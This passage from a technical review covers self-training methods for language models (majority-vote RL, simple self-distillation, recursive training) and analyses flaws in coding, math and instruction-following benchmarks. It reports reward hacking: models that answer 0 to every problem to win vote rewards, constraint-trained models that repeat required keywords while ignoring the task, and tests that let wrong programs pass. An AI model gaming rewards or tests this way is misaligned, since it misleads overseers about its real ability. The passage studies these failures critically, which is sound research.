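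The model can therefore still learn to solve the second problem in the example if something it learns from other problems helps with it. The agreement between the two kinds of update describes only individual steps, and training on correct labels still finished ahead. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many problems share the same error, as with a widespread misconception.

### When voting collapses

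Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that vote-based reinforcement learning can fail when run for long enough. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the sets, training with votes matched the best result from training with correct labels. On the third, DAPO, the two methods performed similarly at first, but performance with votes peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while performance with correct labels continued to improve. Longer training with votes on one of the other sets also caused performance to collapse.

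The reward jumped when the model collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which is an optimal strategy when the reward depends only on agreement. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could win every vote by answering 0 to all mathematics problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. In one example, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In another, it derives the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answers 0. All the attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. The model could still work out the right answers, but training had made it stop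 reporting them.

Once all answers agree, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the reward can no longer correct the model. The failure also fits Wilson and colleagues' account, because answering 0 is an error the model can make on every problem, and its effects add up instead of cancelling.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, at a point chosen with a small set of labelled problems. This works, but it requires some of the outside labels that voting was meant to replace. Yang and colleagues review other remedies, including requiring agreement across related questions and using a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. They note that the reward in all such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

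Whether voting helps also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with voting, and the rest failed or improved briefly before collapsing. Early success on a mathematics model is weak evidence that voting would work elsewhere, especially since random rewards have sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

### Simple self-distillation

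Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, used almost no filter. They took about 10,000 competitive programming problems and had a model write one answer to each. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest with ordinary SFT. No program ran the code, and the model saw no solutions. Scores on LiveCodeBench v6 nevertheless rose for all six models (in percent):

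| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |

Training on answers drawn from the model's ordinary distribution should change nothing on average, but Zhang and colleagues altered the distribution through the sampling settings. A temperature of $T$ replaces each token's probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Truncation then removes improbable tokens, for instance by keeping only the ten most probable.

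The settings for generating training answers varied by model, and testing used separate temperature and truncation settings. In a grid search with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the best combination used a temperature of 2.0 and ten candidate tokens for the training answers, and a temperature of 1.1 for the test answers. With these settings, the trained model scored 49.7%, less than the headline result but 7.3 points above the original model.

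### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the name of a particular variable. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable because each begins a different solution. A low temperature helps the model pick the right token at locks but makes it choose the same branch at every fork. A high temperature varies the branches but causes more errors at locks, so using one temperature for the whole program is a compromise.

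Truncation affects locks and forks differently. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.90 and a hundred wrong ones have 0.001 each. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens, at a temperature of 1, raises the right one to 0.99. At a fork with four good tokens at 0.20 each and two hundred bad ones at 0.001 each, the same rule gives each good token about 0.25. Fine-tuning builds these changes into the model, which can then use a higher temperature at test time without making as many mistakes at locks.

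In their notation, with $S$ for the set of tokens that survive truncation, $K_\theta$ for the total probability the model gives them and $q$ for the distribution that produced the training text, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\log K_\theta + (1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big) + T\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \parallel p_{\theta,T}(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \text{const}$$

where $H_{1/T}$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and $p_{\theta,T}$ is the model's distribution at temperature $T$. The first term moves probability away from the discarded tokens. When $T$ is above 1, the second term rewards an even spread among the surviving ones. The third keeps the model close to the original within that set.

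Two controls suggest that neither better sampling settings at test time nor correct training answers explain the gain. In the first, changing the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%. In the second, the model generated the training answers at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of these answers contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish, but the model trained on them still reached 48.1%.

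These results also raise a problem for the explanation. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would behave just like the original model at the sampling settings that produced the text. Applying the training settings and then the test settings to the original model would therefore give the same result without training. The published sweep doesn't rule this out, because it covers ordinary settings, which apply temperature and truncation once. A perfect fit to near-gibberish would also produce near-gibberish unless the test settings repaired it, so incomplete fitting may be part of why the method works.

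The grid search used LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so the best setting's score is somewhat inflated. But the score on the older v5 problems also rose, from 45.8% to 54.3%, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have had less success with unfiltered answers, though none repeated the original experiment exactly. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) used simple self-distillation as a baseline on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and found almost no improvement on one coding dataset and a weak 18.3% on another. In *UniSD* (2026), the method left accuracy on some datasets at or slightly below the untrained model's, even on the training questions. Lee and Liang, who found that training on unfiltered code answers did harm, used a different version of Qwen3-4B and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which narrows the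 model's choices, whereas a temperature of 2.0 widens them.

These results suggest that the benefit depends on the sampling settings and on the model already writing good code much of the time. An independent run with the original models and settings would be more informative than any of these baselines.

Training without a filter can also work when outside evidence enters at another step. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software repairs, read the available test results and explain what had gone right or wrong. They then trained it only on these unchecked explanations, including those of failed attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, slightly above the 48.0% reached with GRPO.

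### Model collapse from recursive training

The success of simple self-distillation seems to conflict with research on model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on their own text over several generations. One proposed mechanism is the loss of rare material. If a fact appears in one text in a thousand, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that exactly fits a sample without the fact will never write it, and neither will later models trained on its text unless new data brings the fact back.

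*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested recursive training on two base models, OLMo-2 7B and 13B. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote a billion tokens of general text and was then pretrained further on that text. As an opening, it was given either nothing or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The 7B model's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the opening. The 13B model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

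This decline is slow and far milder than the collapse of a model that answers 0 to everything. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model didn't produce a gain either. In a control run with the same training settings, a billion tokens of real text from a later pretraining stage raised the 7B average to 60.6 and left the 13B average at 65.3, so the self-written text caused the decline. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of the text and the scores, which is evidence against lost variety as the main cause. GPT-4o preferred the real documents by a wide margin, which grew in later rounds.

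The studies differ in three ways that could account for their results:

| Study | Self-written text | Rounds | Outside text in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Games that launched without errors | 3, each from the original model | 111 reference games every round |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unchecked code from altered sampling | 1 | None |
| Nakamura and colleagues | General text, mostly unfiltered | 3, each from the previous model | None beyond short openings |

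The kind of text probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues' model practised the task they tested it on, using problems written by other people and sampling settings chosen by the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues' models wrote whatever came next, and that text contained nothing that would lead to better answers on the tests. Nakamura and colleagues argue that the gains from successful self-training come from human choices, such as which problems and settings to use.

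The number of rounds can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo-2 averages had already slipped slightly after the first. But Zhang and colleagues got their positive result after only one round, and a second might undo the gain. The role of fresh data is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues included the reference games in every round and restarted from the original weights each time, both of which should stop errors from accumulating. They didn't test training without these safeguards, so the strict filter may not be the only reason their model improved for three rounds.

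## What coding and mathematics benchmarks measure

Most of the gains reported so far are increases in the share of coding or mathematics problems that a model solves. The tasks range from writing a five-line function to repairing code in a large codebase, so a five-point gain can mean very different things. The last column of this table shows how many percentage points one problem is worth.

| Benchmark | Task | Test problems | An answer passes if | Points per problem |
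|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete a short Python function | 164 | It passes every unit test | 0.61 |
| MBPP | Write a short function from a one-sentence description | 500 | It passes all three tests | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve a programming-contest problem | 131 | It passes every hidden test | 0.76 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in a software project | 500 | It passes new and existing tests | 0.20 |
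| GSM8K | Solve a school word problem | 1,319 | The final number matches | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | Solve a competition problem | 500 | The final expression matches | 0.20 |
| AIME | Solve a harder competition problem | 30 a year | The final integer matches | 3.33 |

### Short functions with unit tests

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, gives the model the first line of a Python function and a comment describing what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs it on about eight test cases. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a Google dataset from the same year, has three tests per problem. Researchers usually include these tests in the prompt because it otherwise wouldn't specify the function's name.

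A handful of tests can miss a mistake. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the only test checks that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 2. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item passes, but for 3, 3, 1 it returns 3 instead of 1. To catch such mistakes, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add automatically generated inputs and compare the program's outputs with those of a reference solution. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, and MBPP+ has about 35 times as many as MBPP.

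HumanEval+ adds more tests to HumanEval, which makes the grading stricter but doesn't change the tasks. Each task is fully described, the answer is short, and the model doesn't have to read existing code or decide what the user wants. A large gain on such tasks may not carry over to harder ones. For instance, SelfCodeAlign raised CodeQwen's score by 21 points on HumanEval+ but by only 3 on LiveCodeBench.

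### Estimating pass@k

Because sampling is random, researchers often have the model write several answers to each problem. If it writes $n$ answers and $c$ of them pass, the usual estimate of pass@k is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is 1 minus the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers and three correct, pass@1 is $1 - 7/10 = 0.30$. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 21 of those sets contain only incorrect answers, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252 \approx 0.92$.

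A more obvious method takes 0.30 as the model's true chance of success and computes $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$. This estimate is too low on average, because an overestimate of the failure rate raises its fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The first formula has no such bias, since any five of the ten answers are a fair sample of five attempts.

A benchmark's score is an average over its problems, so two models with the same score can perform very differently on individual problems. One model might solve 30% of the problems every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but their pass@5 scores are 0.30 and 0.83. The second model's advantage is useful only to someone who can identify a correct answer among the five.

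### Competition problems and unfamiliar languages

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming-contest sites and records when each one appeared, so researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The model has to devise an algorithm that is correct and fast enough to finish within the time limit. Scores labeled "LiveCodeBench v6" aren't always comparable, because the label can refer to the newest batch of 131 problems, which Hübotter and colleagues used, or to the whole collection up to that release, which has more than a thousand.

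Contest problems have precise statements, and models usually solve them in a common programming language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) instead tests six coding agents (models with tools for editing files and running code) on 80 short tasks in each of four languages chosen for their obscurity. One is Brainfuck, whose programs move a pointer along a row of memory cells. Models almost always solve these tasks, such as sorting numbers, in Python.

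| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | Obscure languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2 | 84.1 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 81.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 41.2 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 83.9 | 11.3 |

Kimi K2.5 was within a point of the best LiveCodeBench score but solved only a ninth of the tasks in the obscure programming languages. The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

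Few people need programs in Brainfuck, but many companies use internal languages and configuration formats that don't appear in public code. A LiveCodeBench score is poor evidence of how well a model would handle those. The comparison covers whole agents, including the software around each model, so some of the differences come from that software.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests a model on work that programmers have already done. Each problem comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects and pairs a reported issue with the change that resolved it. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix. A program then applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests that the model does not have access to. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that existing features still work.

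More than half of the 2,294 problems in the original SWE-bench come from two projects, with 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra library SymPy (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. These 500 form SWE-bench Verified.

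OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

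- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue never mentions. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A SymPy problem describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to the hard problems in the audit and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that wrote a correct fix for every issue but could not guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best score is 80.9%, so models may have only about 3 percentage points left to gain without guessing those requirements.

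Some models passed tests they had no fair way to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a parameter that was not in the problem statement but that it recalled from Django's release notes. This evidence of leaked test material was OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting the score.

The audit could find tests that reject correct code much more easily than tests that accept wrong code, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass problems with weak tests. The true number of faulty problems is therefore probably higher than 82.

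### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

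This audit looked for weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review found this in 4.1%. Both reviews covered the same flagged tasks, so even careful reviewers can differ by a factor of two on how many tests are too weak.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4%. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. For others, the model must have guessed or memorized a requirement that the prompt left out.

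### How faulty tests affect a reported gain

Let $p$ be the share of a model's programs that are correct, $r$ the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and $f$ the share of wrong programs that they accept. The benchmark score is

$$\text{score} = p(1-r) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose $r$ and $f$ are both 10%, and training raises $p$ from 40% to 50%. The score rises from 42% to 50%, so the benchmark understates the gain by a fifth. If the error rates are the same for every model, these errors shrink the differences between models' scores but don't change their ranking.

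Training can change the error rates. If $p$ stays at 40% but the model learns to write wrong programs that pass more often, so that $f$ rises from 10% to 20%, the score goes from 42% to 48% without any real improvement. Filtering self-generated answers with tests creates this risk, because the filter keeps wrong programs that pass and discards wrong programs that fail. If the benchmark's tests have the same gaps as the filter's, the score will go up.

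### FrontierCode

Passing the tests is only part of what a software project requires. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which project maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that high-scoring models wrote. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project.

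Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in the first version and spent more than 40 hours on each. The instructions are short, about a third as long as in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model has to work out the rest from the code. Grading uses several methods:

- Tests check the behaviour of the change. If the model has chosen a different function name, a language model can adapt the tests to it, which avoids faults like the one with `get_annotation`.
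- A program runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix has not detected the bug.
- Other checks limit which files the model may change and how much.
- A language model grades style and readability against written criteria.

Each criterion either blocks a merge or only affects the score. A change that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and any other change gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A model's score is therefore lower than its share of acceptable changes. If 60% of a model's changes pass every blocking criterion, and those changes meet 80% of the weighted criteria on average, the model scores 48%.

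One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocking criterion because redirecting the function's output later would separate the first line from the rest. The change would have passed a benchmark that only ran the program. A FrontierCode score therefore partly reflects what particular maintainers consider good practice.

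The two kinds of grading can produce very different scores for the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The FrontierCode score is presumably for the 50 hardest tasks, since the weaker Opus 4.8 had already scored 34.3% on the hardest 100.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. The scores below are percentages. Those for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic's launch comparison, described in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and the rest are from Cognition.

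| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1 | |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 |

The eight models with both scores were within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 and are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Small differences at the top are harder to interpret because the models ran at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning they do before answering. Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting and Carbon at medium. More effort doesn't always improve scores, and Fable 5.2 did worse at its highest setting than at its second-highest. The highest setting cost \$44.70 per task, compared with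 \$6.72 at a lower setting.

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so they stay out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the article they apply the 81% figure to both false positives and false negatives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and reviews benchmarks, labels the benchmark's earlier version "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

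### Final answers in mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks are easier to run, since the grading program only has to find the final answer and compare it with the stored one. GSM8K consists of word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 is a sample of problems from US high-school competitions, whose answers can be fractions, intervals or algebraic expressions. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes them easy to compare and hard to guess. Researchers also use new competitions each year, such as AIME 2026, because the problems are less likely to be in the models' training data.

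A grading program can mark a correct answer wrong. If a response ends by correctly saying that a farmer has 18 eggs left after 3 days, a program that takes the last number in the text will record 3 as the answer. A program that compares text literally will reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Most evaluations therefore use an algebra program to compare expressions and ask the model to put its answer in a marked box, but a correct answer outside the box is still marked wrong.

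A model can raise its score by making fewer of these errors, without getting better at mathematics. If a model solves half of the problems but writes a fifth of its correct answers in a form the program can't read, it scores 40%. Fine-tuning that only teaches the expected format raises the score to 50%. Self-generated training data often has this format because a filter that checks the final answer discards every solution it can't read.

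The prompt template, the fixed text and markers around each question, can matter even more. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, turning on thinking mode raised untrained Qwen3-8B's average score from 19.3% to 63.1% without changing its weights. A fair comparison has to use the template that suits each model best, or at least report results for more than one.

A stored answer can also be wrong, in which case the program marks correct solutions as wrong. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%. This hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but for models that score between 96% and 98%, errors in the answer key may be as common as the models' own mathematical errors.

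This kind of scoring doesn't check the reasoning. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though the method is invalid. In competition problems, a model can reach the answer by extending a pattern from a few small cases without proving that it continues. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites research that found many inconsistencies and factual errors in models' written reasoning. A high score is good evidence that a model can find answers to problems of that type, but weaker evidence that it can write a valid proof or explain a solution to a student.

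### Which benchmarks still separate models

As of late 2026, most of these benchmarks can no longer distinguish the strongest models. Leading models have solved nearly all of GSM8K, MATH-500 and HumanEval since 2025. In a comparison by Sharma and colleagues, six agents of very different ability scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed".

New benchmarks also quickly become too easy for the best models. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for testing AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and Fable 5 later reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, however, is 49.1%.

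### Older benchmarks and small models

Research on self-generated data mostly uses the older benchmarks because they are still difficult for the small models it usually studies. Before training, the six models in Zhang and colleagues' study of simple self-distillation scored between 12.7% and 69.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, and Qwen3-4B scored 59.3% on AIME 2026 in Lee and Liang's experiments. A benchmark is most informative when scores are in this middle range. On FrontierCode, most small models would probably score close to zero before and after training. Even Kimi K2.6, the best open model when the benchmark appeared, scored 3.8% on the 50 hardest tasks.

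Researchers also have practical reasons to use small models and older benchmarks. A university group can train a 4-billion-parameter model many times with different data, and can grade thousands of short answers automatically and very cheaply. The older benchmarks are public, and researchers can use them to compare their results with those in earlier papers. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so a researcher would need Cognition's cooperation to test each version of a model.

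These choices limit what the results show. A method that raises a small model's score from 20% to 25% has helped it with problems that much stronger models already solve. A developer could often get a similar or larger gain by training the small model on a stronger model's answers, as happened in *Phantom Gains* and with StarCoder2-3B. Self-generated data would be most valuable for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to learn from, but most published experiments don't test them.

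The tasks also suit the training methods unusually well because they are short and fully specified, and a program can check the result. A filter on the training data can therefore be nearly as strict as the benchmark. Most software work lacks these features, so a gain on HumanEval+ or LiveCodeBench does not show whether the model has become better at reading a large codebase or working out what a vague request means.

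Light and colleagues' experiment raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to ordinary programming. The faults that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark matter less for scores in this range than for scores near the top. If 16% of the problems are impossible for the model both before and after training, a gain of 5 points on the whole set is a gain of about 6 points on the rest. Weak tests and leaked solutions are more serious, because either could raise a model's score even if it had not become better at fixing software.

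## What instruction-following benchmarks measure

Unlike coding and mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot don't have a right answer. Researchers measure instruction following in two main ways. A program can check simple constraints on an answer, such as its length, or a language model can judge the answer as a whole. Because these methods measure different things, training can raise one score while lowering the other.

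### IFEval

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Include or avoid certain words, or use a word a given number of times |
| Language | Write the whole answer in a given language |
| Length | Keep to a number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
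| Content | Add a postscript, or placeholders such as [address] |
| Format | Use bullet points, a title or JSON |
| Combination | Repeat the request before answering, or give two answers |
| Case | Write only in capitals, or only in lower case |
| Start and end | Finish with a given phrase, or put the answer in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |

Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints. The researchers used a language model to help remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

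Strict accuracy applies the check to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can reject answers that a person would accept. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks used for bold make the check fail. Loose accuracy therefore tests eight versions of each answer: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The answer passes if any version does. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that is too long if deleting a line brings it under the limit.

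Researchers can also calculate accuracy by prompt or by constraint. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of meeting all the constraints in a prompt with three. In 2023, GPT-4's strict accuracy was 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by constraint, and its loose accuracy was 79.3% and 85.4%. These four IFEval scores differ by up to 8.5 points, and papers vary in which they report. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four.

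The program checks only the constraints. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, so a short answer that names the wrong person passes. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a stricter version that gives zero to answers that are incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. A fluent answer with the wrong name would still pass.

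### IFBench

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The paper introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or making every Nth word French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

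Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models to follow constraints. They attached one or more constraints to each prompt from a public SFT dataset, then used GRPO with a reward for every constraint that a program found satisfied. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. They started from a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, that had already had SFT and DPO. The scores are percentages:

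| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers compared by an LLM judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model was trained on IFEval's constraint types, so its 92.2% score on that benchmark doesn't measure how well it handles new ones. The 19-point gain on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill, because IFBench's constraint types were new to the model.

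Other experiments by the same group show why IFEval alone can mislead. A model trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, had a lower IFEval score than when the ranges matched. With the same training prompts, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

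The score on AlpacaEval dropped 12 points because the reward depended only on meeting the constraints, not on doing the rest of the task well. In one printed example, the prompt asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit. It also requires at least 972 words, four unrelated keywords, at least five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The over-trained model's answer keeps repeating the required words in bold and never mentions the price.

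Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer handled the rest of the prompt. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, the model's answers from before the training got higher ratings than its answers from after it.

The same training produced a more extreme result on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model reached 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval and 15.3% on GSM8K. Constraint training isn't the only cause of the low scores, since the model had received no other post-training. But a developer who looked only at IFEval would have thought it was a capable assistant.

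To fix this, they added a general reward model. An answer that earned a reward for its constraints gained another point if the reward model scored it above a threshold set near the average score, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%. IFEval was 86.1%, still 5 points above its starting value, but IFBench reached only 30%, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints was lost. Shorter training may account for some of the loss, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and their runs typically took about 2,000.

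### LIFT

In October 2026, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues proposed in *LIFT* that the score include the task itself. In each LIFT task, the model drafts a document from a topic and usually an outline. Most constraints apply to a single section. For example, the history section of a document about the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the competition began. Programs check the first two requirements, and the language model Gemma-4-31b checks the third. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%, so an answer made only of keywords earns very little.

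The strongest models do well when each constraint applies to a particular section, but less well when the constraints apply to a whole document with no outline. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on the first kind of task and 71% on the second, while Kimi K3 averaged 95% and 84%.

Goldstein and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, once on IFTrain and once on their own tasks. In the table, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are benchmarks by other groups that include requirements on content, and neither training set imitates them. Scores are in percent:

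| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

When training on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median answer to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty headings or one repeated phrase. Training on LIFT didn't cause this, even in a version without outlines that was much more similar to IFTrain. This suggests that the content requirements prevented the collapse, although the two datasets also cover different topics.

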